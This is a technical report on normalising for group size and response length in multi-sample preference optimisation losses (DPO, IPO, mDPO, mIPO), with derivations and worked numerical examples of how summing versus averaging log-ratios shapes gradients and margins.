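# Normalising for group size and response length in multi-sample preference optimisation

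## Preference losses on single responses and on groups

Multi-sample preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between groups of responses. In ordinary preference training, a person or an automatic judge marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. In both cases, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is calculated from one score for each side. Each score combines the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens (words or pieces of words), and a group of eight 500-token responses contains 4,000 tokens. The choice between adding and averaging these probabilities determines how much each prompt, response and token counts in training.

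### The likelihood of a response

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The likelihood of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

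$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. The product shrinks towards zero very fast, so software works with its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

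Every term in the log-likelihood sum is zero or negative, so its magnitude grows with the length of the response. If every token in both responses has probability 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-likelihood of −69.3 and a 200-token response has one of −138.6.

Preference training usually starts from a model that people have already fine-tuned on good answers. A frozen copy of that starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays available throughout. The log-ratio of a response is its log-likelihood under the trained model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model:

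$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

At the first training step the two models are identical, so $\Delta(y)$ is zero for every response. After that, it measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's log-probability. Each token's term can be positive or negative, so the log-ratio does not fall steadily with length as the log-likelihood does. But it is still a sum over tokens, so longer responses can reach larger magnitudes.

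### The losses for a single pair: DPO and IPO

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward $r$ and the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The subscripts stand for the winning and losing responses. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a probability of 1 would require an infinite difference.

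The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying from the reference model. Its objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. The best policy for any reward $r$ has a known form, $\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

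$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the term on the chosen side cancels the one on the rejected side. (Each side of a single pair carries exactly one copy of it.) What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

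$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

The quantity $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ is the implicit reward, a score that one can read off the language model's own likelihoods. The bracket is the margin.

A large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Because $\beta$ multiplies the margin, a smaller shift in the likelihoods gives the same loss when $\beta$ is larger. For example, to bring the argument of the sigmoid to 2, the margin must reach 20 when $\beta=0.1$ but only 2 when $\beta=1$.

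The gradient, derived by Rafailov and colleagues, shows the same effect. A gradient step raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. At the start of training, $m=0$ and the sigmoid factor is 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 and to 0.0025 at a margin of 60, by which point the pair has saturated and has almost no further effect on the model. The factor is useful because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate.

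Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, replaces the sigmoid with a squared distance to a fixed target. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it because of a weakness in DPO. If the data show $y_w$ beating $y_l$ every time, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit them with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then gives $y_l$ a probability of zero whatever the coefficient on the KL term. Small samples produce this situation constantly. A response that judges would prefer 80 per cent of the time has a perfect record after a single comparison. The IPO loss is

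$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is again the strength of the KL term. (The original has an extra factor of $\tau$ in front, which rescales the loss and leaves its minimum where it was.) With $\tau=0.1$ the target margin is 5, so training aims to make the ratio of chosen to rejected likelihood $e^5$, or about 148, times what it was under the reference model. With $\tau=1$ the target is 0.5 and the factor only 1.65. The gradient of IPO shrinks as the margin nears the target, and beyond it changes sign and pulls the margin back, whereas DPO always pushes outward, however faintly. The experiments in which Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference were toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model.

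IPO gives every pair the same target, however much better the chosen response is. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the signal on pairs with a small true difference in reward and damps it on pairs with a large one. The target is also relative to the reference model, a point that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) develops. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-likelihood 8 above that of the chosen one, perhaps only because the chosen one is longer. Training that exactly meets a target of 5 still leaves the rejected response ahead by 3.

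The symbol for the coefficient varies between papers. Azar and colleagues use $\tau$ in both losses, while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses $\beta$ in IPO. This report uses $\beta$ for the sigmoid loss and $\tau$ for IPO.

### Why compare groups

Some qualities belong to no single response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of a prompt that asks for a random digit. An answer of 3 is no better than an answer of 5, and a judge who sees one of each has nothing to go on. A judge who sees ten answers from each of two models can easily prefer the set that covers the digits to the set that is mostly sevens. (The Llama 3 model in their experiment did favour 7 heavily before training.)

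For example, suppose the chosen group is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the rejected group is 7, 7, 3, 7, 7. A loss that raises every chosen response and lowers every rejected one pushes 7 up once and down four times. It pushes 3 up once and down once, and it raises 1, 5 and 9. Overall, this flattens the distribution. A single pair from the same data might rank 3 above 7 or 7 above 3, and either label would be false on its own.

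The same is true of variety in fiction, because a fantasy story is not worse than a mystery, but five fantasy stories may be worse than five stories in different genres. Wang and colleagues built their chosen groups by asking Llama 3-8B for a fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror story on each prompt. They built their rejected groups by giving the older Llama 2-7B the plain prompt five times. The chosen and rejected groups therefore differ in both model and variety, and either difference may contribute to a gain in story quality after training. The link between group and property is clearer in their image experiment, where the chosen group for each of 50 occupations holds six pictures, one for each combination of three races and two genders.

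Unreliable labels are a separate reason to compare groups. Suppose every chosen response comes from a 70-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from an 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody has checked individual pairs. The larger model's responses are better on average, but in many pairs its response is worse. Wang and colleagues observe that a comparison of totals over $k$ responses is more likely to give the right order as $k$ grows. If quality is normally distributed with equal spread for both models, and their means are half a standard deviation apart, a random pair has the correct label about 64 per cent of the time, while the mean of five chosen responses exceeds the mean of five rejected ones about 79 per cent of the time. This argument applies only when labels are noisy, and in their experiments the advantage of groups largely disappeared once GPT-4o had labelled the data.

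The most practical reason is that preference datasets often already contain several responses per prompt, each with a score from a person or a reward model. Preparing this data for DPO means keeping one chosen and one rejected response per prompt and discarding the rest, which Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, consider a waste of usable supervision. Keeping the rest takes more memory, since a straightforward implementation must hold the intermediate results for every response in the group until it has computed the loss.

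### Where group sizes come from

When the dataset is fixed, the designer chooses the group sizes. Leng and colleagues sampled responses from 16 models, scored them with a reward model, and took the top eight as the chosen group and the bottom eight as the rejected group. They dropped prompts where the scores at the boundary overlapped, and they discarded the scores after forming the groups, so the responses within each group are unranked. They call this a group size of 16 because they count both groups together. Here, $k$ is the number of responses in each group, so $k = 8$.

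For mathematics problems, the split between chosen and rejected responses is not fixed. In the same paper's online experiments, the model being trained wrote eight answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker sorted them into correct and incorrect. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a given problem three times in four will produce exactly four correct and four incorrect answers in about 9 per cent of such batches. Even at a success rate of one half, which makes a balanced split most likely, it occurs only 27 per cent of the time. Splits of six against two or one against seven are ordinary, and eight against none gives no comparison at all. Easier problems have larger chosen groups and smaller rejected ones, so a loss whose scale depends on group size will treat easy and hard problems differently.

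### Notation and the two choices

The log-ratio of a response splits into token log-ratios,

$$\delta_t(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and the remaining symbols build on these.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert y\rvert$ | length | number of tokens in response $y$ |
| $\delta_t(y)$ | token log-ratio | change in the log-probability of token $t$ since the reference model |
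| $\Delta(y)$ | response log-ratio | $\sum_t\delta_t(y)$ |
| $G_w,\;G_l$ | chosen group, rejected group | responses to one prompt that share a label |
| $k_w,\;k_l$ | group sizes | number of responses in $G_w$ and in $G_l$ |
| $S(G)$ | group score | one number computed from the log-ratios in $G$ |
| $m$ | margin | $S(G_w)-S(G_l)$ |

The sigmoid loss is still $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and the squared loss is still $(m-\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. With one response on each side, $S$ equals $\Delta$ and both losses reduce to the formulas for pairs. The group score does not include the coefficient $\beta$, so the margin $m$ has the same units in both losses.

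The open question is how to compute $S(G)$. The simplest candidates all have the form

$$S(G)=a\sum_{y\in G}b_y\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y\rvert}\delta_t(y).$$

Setting $b_y=1$ sums over the tokens of a response, and setting $b_y=1/\lvert y\rvert$ averages over them. Likewise, $a=1$ sums over the responses in a group of size $k$, and $a=1/k$ averages over them, as Wang and colleagues do in mDPO and mIPO, their multi-sample versions of the two losses. Each token has weight $a\,b_y$ in the score. Standard DPO sums over tokens and has only one response per side, so a sum and a mean over responses are equal. A loss on groups of more than one response requires a choice between a sum and a mean over responses as well as over tokens.

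## What happens when log-likelihoods are simply added

Adding over both responses and tokens ($a=1$, $b_y=1$) is the choice that basic probability suggests. If a model writes $k$ responses to one prompt independently, the probability that it writes exactly those $k$ texts is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(G\mid x)=\prod_{y\in G}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Wang and colleagues start from this product before they replace it with a geometric mean to remove the effect of group size. The responses need not come from the model in training. A text by another model still has a likelihood under this one, and the product is the chance that independent sampling would have produced the whole set. Taking logarithms and subtracting the same quantity for the reference model gives the summed group score:

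$$S(G)=\sum_{y\in G}\Delta(y)=\sum_{y\in G}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y\rvert}\delta_t(y).$$

A single 200-token response contributes 200 terms to this score, and a group of eight 1,000-token responses contributes 8,000. Both sums go through the same sigmoid with the same $\beta$. The numerical examples in this section are this report's calculations, not measurements from a training run.

### The gradient of the summed loss

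The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ with $m=S(G_w)-S(G_l)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_{y\in G_w}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\sum_{y\in G_l}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

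With one response per side, this is the ordinary DPO gradient. Every chosen token has gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, and every rejected token has the same weight with the opposite sign. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also expands the DPO gradient token by token.

Group size and response length set the number of terms in the bracket, and more terms make the gradient larger. They also set the size of the margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, and a larger positive margin makes the gradient smaller.

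At the first training step, $m=0$ and each token has weight $\beta/2$ regardless of how many tokens there are, so a side with $N$ tokens has total weight $\beta N/2$. The gradient may grow more slowly than this. Its norm grows in proportion to $N$ if all the token gradients point the same way, and to $\sqrt N$ if they are unrelated. Some token gradients also cancel, because, as *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) points out, the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt often begin with the same tokens, and the contributions of shared tokens drop out of the difference.

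### A larger gradient at first, then earlier saturation

Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +0.005 for every chosen token and −0.005 for every rejected token. Each chosen token is about half a per cent more probable than under the reference model, and each rejected token about half a per cent less. For one pair of 200-token responses, the chosen log-ratio is $200\times0.005=1$ and the rejected one is −1, so the margin $m$ is 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled margin $\beta m$ is 0.2 and the sigmoid factor $\sigma(-0.2)$ is 0.45, slightly below its starting value of 0.5.

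The table shows the effect of applying the same change per token to larger groups and longer responses. The last two columns give the total token weight on one side, which is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ times the number of tokens on that side.

| Responses per side | Tokens per response | Scaled margin | Sigmoid factor | Total weight at first step | Total weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
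| 1 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.27 | 50 | 27 |
| 8 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 80 | 27 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 | 400 | 0.27 |

At the first step, the group of eight long responses has 40 times the total weight of the single short pair. After a change of half a per cent per token, it has about one thirty-fourth of the pair's weight. The group's scaled margin is then 8, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.97 per cent under the Bradley-Terry model, although the model being trained has changed no more per token than it has for the short pair.

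The sigmoid factor falls to 0.12 when the scaled margin reaches 2, which requires each token's log-ratio to move by $10/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens per side. That is 0.05 for the single short pair and 0.00125 for the group with 8,000 tokens per side. The larger group therefore provides little training signal to change each token's probability by more than a fraction of a per cent.

How much sooner saturation arrives depends on how the token gradients are related. In plain gradient descent with unrelated token gradients of equal size, each log-ratio moves at a rate that does not depend on $N$, and the margin grows at a rate proportional to $N$, so the large group reaches a given scaled margin in 1/40 of the steps. If a single parameter moved every log-ratio together, both its speed and its effect on the margin would grow with $N$, and the large group would need only 1/1,600 of the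 steps. Real models lie between these extremes, and they are usually trained with the Adam optimiser, whose step size depends little on the overall scale of the gradient. But Adam acts on the combined gradient of a batch, so it cannot restore the balance between prompts within the batch.

Sasaki and Sato measured how strongly the sigmoid factor concentrates training on a minority of single pairs. They summed each pair's sigmoid factor over training, using GPT-2 models and 1,000 pairs from a public human-preference dataset. The 10 per cent of pairs with the largest totals held about 11 per cent of the overall weight early on and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). In their theory, which approximates the model as linear in its parameters, the pairs with the smallest margins eventually determine the update's direction. If margins are summed over groups, a small margin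 may only mean that a prompt has few or short responses. Such prompts would dominate late training even if the model had learned them as well per token as the others. This is an inference from the formula, because Sasaki and Sato did not vary group size.

A wrongly ordered group has the opposite problem. If chosen tokens in the example have instead fallen by 0.005 and rejected tokens have risen by 0.005, the sigmoid factor rises to 0.55 for the single short pair and to almost 1 for the group of eight long responses. The total weights are then 11 and 800, so the large group has 73 times the weight of the small one. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the corresponding effect for $\beta$ in a related loss that uses average log-likelihoods per token. A larger $\beta$ strengthens updates on negative margins and makes the gradient decay faster on positive ones, so it changes the weighting of examples as well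 as the scale of the gradient. In a summed loss, the number of tokens has the same effect.

IPO's squared loss does not saturate, so adding log-likelihoods causes a different error. With $\tau=0.1$, the target margin is 5. The single short pair has a margin of 2, so the gradient still pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Eight 200-token responses per side have a margin of 16, which overshoots the target by 11 and reverses the gradient, so training lowers the chosen responses and raises the rejected ones. At 1,000 tokens the margin is 80 and the reversed push is almost seven times stronger. For a group of eight, the summed margin reaches the target when the average chosen response has gained a factor of only $e^{5/8}$, or 1.87, in likelihood relative to the average rejected one, compared with 148 for a single pair.

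### When the two sides have different sizes

In all the examples so far the two sides had equally many tokens. If they do not, the summed margin can change even when training has affected every response in the same way. Let every response log-ratio in both groups shift by the same amount $s$. The chosen score changes by $k_w s$ and the rejected score by $k_l s$, so

$$m\;\rightarrow\;m+(k_w-k_l)\,s.$$

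If a group has two chosen and six rejected responses and every log-ratio falls by 1, the chosen score falls by 2, the rejected score falls by 6, and the margin between them rises by 4. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting margin of zero, the preference probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The likelihood of each chosen response relative to each rejected one is unchanged, so the model has learned nothing about which responses are better.

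A general fall of this kind is common in DPO training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven papers reporting that DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred response. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. The DPO loss can also be derived from a version of the reward-maximisation problem in which the KL penalty covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, any optimal solution of this version gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. Its log-ratio is then at most $-1$, whether it was chosen or rejected. This result describes optimal solutions to this problem and does not predict the course of a particular training run.

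*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which DPO drives both the chosen and the rejected probability towards zero. A summed loss with more rejected than chosen responses would decrease if all their probabilities fell together in this way.

The summed loss also rewards such a fall directly. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem begin with the same sentence. With four chosen and four rejected responses, its contributions cancel, as Sasaki and Sato describe for pairs. With two chosen and six rejected, the loss pushes the sentence's likelihood up twice and down six times. At the first step with $\beta=0.1$, each shared token has a net weight of $0.05\times(2-6)=-0.2$. With six chosen and two rejected, the net weight is +0.2. In the online setting that Leng and colleagues studied, where a checker splits the model's own answers into correct and incorrect ones, a summed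 loss would therefore make common phrasing less likely on hard problems and more likely on easy ones.

Response length causes the same failure even when each side has only one response. If every token's log-ratio shifts by $s$, the margin changes by $(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)\,s$. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 300, and every token's log-ratio falls by 0.01. The chosen response's log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 3, so the margin rises by 2.

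The effects of group size and response length multiply. Two chosen responses of 100 tokens each total 200 tokens, while six rejected responses of 300 tokens each total 1,800, so the same fall of 0.01 per token raises the margin by 16. At $\beta=0.1$, the scaled margin rises by 1.6, which equals the earlier gain for eight pairs of 200-token responses with real differences of 0.005 per token in each direction.

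Some datasets have such length differences by design. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to stay with a promising line of thought. Their chosen response completes that line, and their rejected response is the original text, in which the model left it and tried others, so the rejected response will often be longer. They avoid DPO's summed score because it makes the preference signal depend on length. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small language model, gives the same reason for dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens.

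Lu and colleagues used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on two subsets of the UltraFeedback preference dataset, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. The model averaged 49.7 per cent on five benchmarks before this training. It reached 51.0 after training on the subset with longer chosen responses, but dropped to 40.6 on the other, where its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 37 to 6. The two subsets may also differ in content, so this comparison alone does not show that the loss function caused the drop. But when they repeated the training on the subset with shorter chosen responses, this time computing the DPO loss from the same number of randomly sampled tokens from each response in a pair, the average was 49.7. Most of the drop therefore came from the way DPO adds up token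 log-likelihoods.

They argue that a longer chosen response leads to an overestimated reward and a shorter one to an underestimated reward. This holds when the chosen tokens have gained probability, as in the example with +0.005. When all tokens have lost probability, the effect reverses, and a longer *rejected* response inflates the margin. They also argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. The additional tokens do have this effect at first, but the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in their formula shrinks as the margin grows. The token counts may explain the collapse more simply. If the rejected response is always longer, every update pushes more tokens down than up, and sampling equal numbers of tokens removes that imbalance.

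### The constant that no longer cancels

Unequal groups also break a step in the derivation of DPO, the cancellation of the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ between the two sides. If the reward of a group is the sum of its members' rewards, the chosen side has $k_w$ copies of this term and the rejected side has $k_l$:

$$\sum_{y\in G_w}r(x,y)-\sum_{y\in G_l}r(x,y)=\beta m+(k_w-k_l)\,\beta\log Z(x).$$

With two chosen and six rejected responses, $-4\beta\log Z(x)$ is left over. This term can be large. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is at least as large as their average reward. If that average is 1, the leftover term is −4 or lower, while the largest scaled margin for these group sizes in the examples above was 1.6.

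Wang and colleagues derive the group reward in one step and write the constant as a function of the prompt alone. This is correct as long as all groups have the same size. For $k$ independent responses whose rewards add up, the group's normalising term is $Z(x)^k$, so the constant is $k\beta\log Z(x)$, which also depends on $k$.

An implementation that adds log-ratios omits the $\log Z(x)$ term and runs without error, but its loss no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model as DPO's does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. DPO depends on this freedom because comparisons between single responses do not determine the absolute level of a reward. When rewards are summed over groups of unequal size, however, adding a constant to every reward does change the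 preference probabilities. Suppose two chosen responses have a reward of 1 each and six rejected ones have a reward of 0. The difference in totals is 2, and the chosen group wins with a probability of 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward makes the totals 22 and 60, so the chosen group almost certainly loses. Fixing the level of the rewards so that $\log Z(x)=0$ removes the term, but the preference probabilities for groups then depend on that convention.

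*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies a group loss to image generators, defines the reward of a group as a weighted sum over its members. The constant cancels if the weights on the two sides have equal totals. The paper meets this condition by weighting each sample by the distance of its score from the mean of all samples for the prompt, in standard deviations. If two of eight samples score 1 and the other six score 0, the two have weights of 1.73 each and the six have weights of 0.58 each, which makes 3.46 on each side. The total per side is 4 for an even split and 2.65 for a split of one against seven, so the scale of the margin still varies somewhat with the split. Averaging within each group also cancels the constant, because the weights on each side then add up to 1.

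When the score is a plain sum, each response contributes one $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, whether it has 100 tokens or 300, so differences in length do not prevent these terms from cancelling.

### When adding and averaging give the same loss

Much of this trouble disappears if every group in the dataset has the same size. Let $\bar m$ be the margin between the group means. With $k$ responses on both sides of every prompt, the summed margin is $k\bar m$, and

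$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,k\bar m)=-\log\sigma\big((k\beta)\,\bar m\big).$$

A summed loss with coefficient $\beta$ is therefore exactly the same function of the model's parameters as an averaged loss with coefficient $k\beta$, and the two have the same gradient at every step. With eight responses per side, adding at $\beta=0.1$ is averaging at $\beta=0.8$. Anyone who tunes $\beta$ separately for each of the two losses over a wide enough range will find the same best model. For IPO,

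$$\Big(k\bar m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2=k^2\Big(\bar m-\frac{1}{2k\tau}\Big)^2,$$

so adding divides the target for the average by $k$ and multiplies the whole loss by $k^2$. With $k=8$ and $\tau=0.1$, the target falls from 5 to 0.625 and the loss grows 64-fold. The factor of 64 does not move the minimum of this loss, but it does matter when training adds a second term, such as one that raises the likelihood of chosen responses directly, because it changes the balance between the two.

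The equivalence also lets us interpret the early saturation in terms of the original objective. For $k$ independent responses, the KL divergence between the trained and the reference model is $k$ times the divergence for one response. A penalty of $\beta$ on the group divergence is therefore a penalty of $k\beta$ on the single-response divergence. If log-likelihoods are added and $\beta$ is left unchanged, larger groups hold the model closer to the reference model.

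If group size varies between prompts, no single value of $\beta$ makes the summed and averaged losses equal. For example, when the summed loss uses $\beta = 0.1$, its effective coefficient is 0.2 for prompts with two responses per side and 0.8 for prompts with eight. If a prompt has different numbers of chosen and rejected responses, even a separate $\beta$ for each prompt does not make the losses equal. With two chosen and six rejected responses, the summed loss multiplies the mean chosen log-ratio by 0.2 and the mean rejected log-ratio by 0.6, whereas an averaged loss multiplies both by the same number.

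With a summed loss, changing the group size at a fixed $\beta$ also changes the effective coefficient. Raising $k$ from 1 to 5 at $\beta=0.1$, for example, would raise the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5, and a change in quality could come from either the larger group or the larger coefficient. Such a shift can happen by accident. Leng and colleagues, who average rather than sum, used eight responses per side for their smaller models and halved the group size for a 32-billion-parameter model to save computation. With a summed loss and the same $\beta$, halving the group size would also have halved the effective coefficient.

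The same argument applies to tokens. If all responses had exactly 200 tokens, adding token log-ratios at $\beta=0.1$ would equal averaging them at $\beta=20$, which is why coefficients for averaged scores look so large (*Limite 1B* uses 5). But while a designer can often give every prompt the same number of responses, the responses almost never have the same length.

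## Averaging over the responses in a group

The simplest way to keep the margin from scaling with group size is to average the log-ratios in each group. Wang and colleagues do this in multi-sample DPO (mDPO) and multi-sample IPO (mIPO). Both losses still sum the token log-ratios within each response.

### The mDPO and mIPO losses

The derivation begins with a reward $r(G,x)$ for a whole group. The probability that a judge prefers one group to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

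$$p(G_w\succ G_l\mid x)=\Phi\big(r(G_w,x)-r(G_l,x)\big),$$

and setting $\Phi$ to the sigmoid gives the Bradley-Terry model for groups. The language model should earn a high group reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{G\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(G,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues then carry over DPO's solution for the reward, with the group in place of the response:

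$$r(G,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(G\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)}+\text{const}(x).$$

This formula needs a likelihood for a group. For $k$ independent responses it is the product of their likelihoods, which leads to the summed score and its problems. To avoid the effect of group size, the paper takes the $k$-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the likelihoods. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the group score becomes

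$$S(G)=\frac1k\sum_{y\in G}\Delta(y),$$

and the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac1{k_w}\sum_{y\in G_w}\Delta(y)-\frac1{k_l}\sum_{y\in G_l}\Delta(y)\Big]\Big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mIPO}}=\Big(\frac1{k_w}\sum_{y\in G_w}\Delta(y)-\frac1{k_l}\sum_{y\in G_l}\Delta(y)-\frac1{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

If every response's log-ratio shifts by the same amount, both averages shift by that amount, so the margin doesn't change, whatever the group sizes. The gradient weight of a token is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)/k_w$ on the chosen side and $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)/k_l$ on the rejected side. With two chosen and six rejected responses and $\beta=0.1$, the weights are 0.025 and 0.0083 at the first step. Each token in a sentence that opens all eight responses therefore has a net weight of $2\times0.025-6\times0.0083=0$, whereas the summed loss lowers the sentence's probability.

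A drawback of averaging is that each response counts for less in a larger group. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in eight attempts, each token of the correct answer has a weight of 0.05 at the first step and each token of an incorrect one has 0.007. This sevenfold difference is useful when the checker is reliable, but it reinforces the error if the checker has accepted a wrong answer. All responses in a group also share one sigmoid factor, even if the model already ranks some of them correctly. Leng and colleagues write group losses as a general function of the two sets of scores, which also covers losses that compare responses pair by pair or sum exponentiated scores.

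The averaged score still depends on length because $\Delta(y)$ is a sum over tokens. In the earlier example with two chosen responses of 100 tokens each and six rejected ones of 300 each, a fall of 0.01 per token raised the summed margin by 16, and it still raises the averaged margin by 2. Within a group, a 300-token response also has three times the total token weight of a 100-token one.

### Where the factor 1/k comes from

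The $k$-th root looks ad hoc, and the result is not a probability. Suppose a model can give only two responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5. Each of the four ordered pairs of responses has a geometric mean probability of 0.5, so their "likelihoods" add up to 2 instead of 1.

The average also follows from the objective above without any geometric mean, if one reads the KL term as Wang and colleagues write it, as a divergence between distributions of single responses. The derivation that follows is this report's own. Since the joint divergence for $k$ independent responses is $k$ times the divergence for one, a penalty of $\beta$ on the single-response divergence is a penalty of $\beta/k$ on the joint one. DPO's solution, applied to the joint distribution, has $\beta/k$ where it used to have $\beta$:

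$$r(G,x)=\frac{\beta}{k}\log\frac{\prod_{y\in G}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\prod_{y\in G}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\frac{\beta}{k}\log Z_k(x)=\beta\cdot\frac1k\sum_{y\in G}\Delta(y)+\frac{\beta}{k}\log Z_k(x).$$

Here $Z_k(x)$ is the average of $e^{k\,r(G,x)/\beta}$ over groups of $k$ responses from the reference model. The ordinary product likelihood with a smaller coefficient gives the averaged log-ratio.

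*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) makes the opposite choice for image generators. Its KL term covers the joint distribution of a set of images, so its population-level loss contains the plain product, with no root. Each loss is consistent with its own objective. The two sets in PopAlign always have the same size $N$, so its loss with coefficient $\beta$ equals an averaged loss with coefficient $N\beta$.

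The derivation of the average is exact only under a condition on the reward. The solution assigns each group a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(G,x)/\beta}$. A language model that samples its responses independently can match this only if the exponential splits into one factor per response. It does so if the group reward is the average of single-response rewards:

$$e^{k\,r(G,x)/\beta}=\prod_{y\in G}e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z_k(x)=Z(x)^k,\qquad \frac{\beta}{k}\log Z_k(x)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

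The constant is then the same for every group size, so it cancels even when two chosen responses are compared with six rejected ones. If the group reward were a sum instead, the same steps would give a different optimal model for each $k$, and no single model could fit a dataset with mixed group sizes.

### What an average can learn about variety

A preference for varied groups does not meet this condition. Suppose again that the two responses are A and B, that the reward is 1 if a group of two contains both and 0 otherwise, and that $\beta=1$. The optimal joint distribution gives mixed pairs a total probability of 88 per cent. Two independent draws from one model differ at most half the time, so no model sampled this way can reach 88 per cent.

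The averaged score also cannot represent a preference for a mixed pair over both AA and BB. The pairs AA and BB score $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$, and the mixed pair scores their average, $(\Delta(A)+\Delta(B))/2$, which can never be higher than both.

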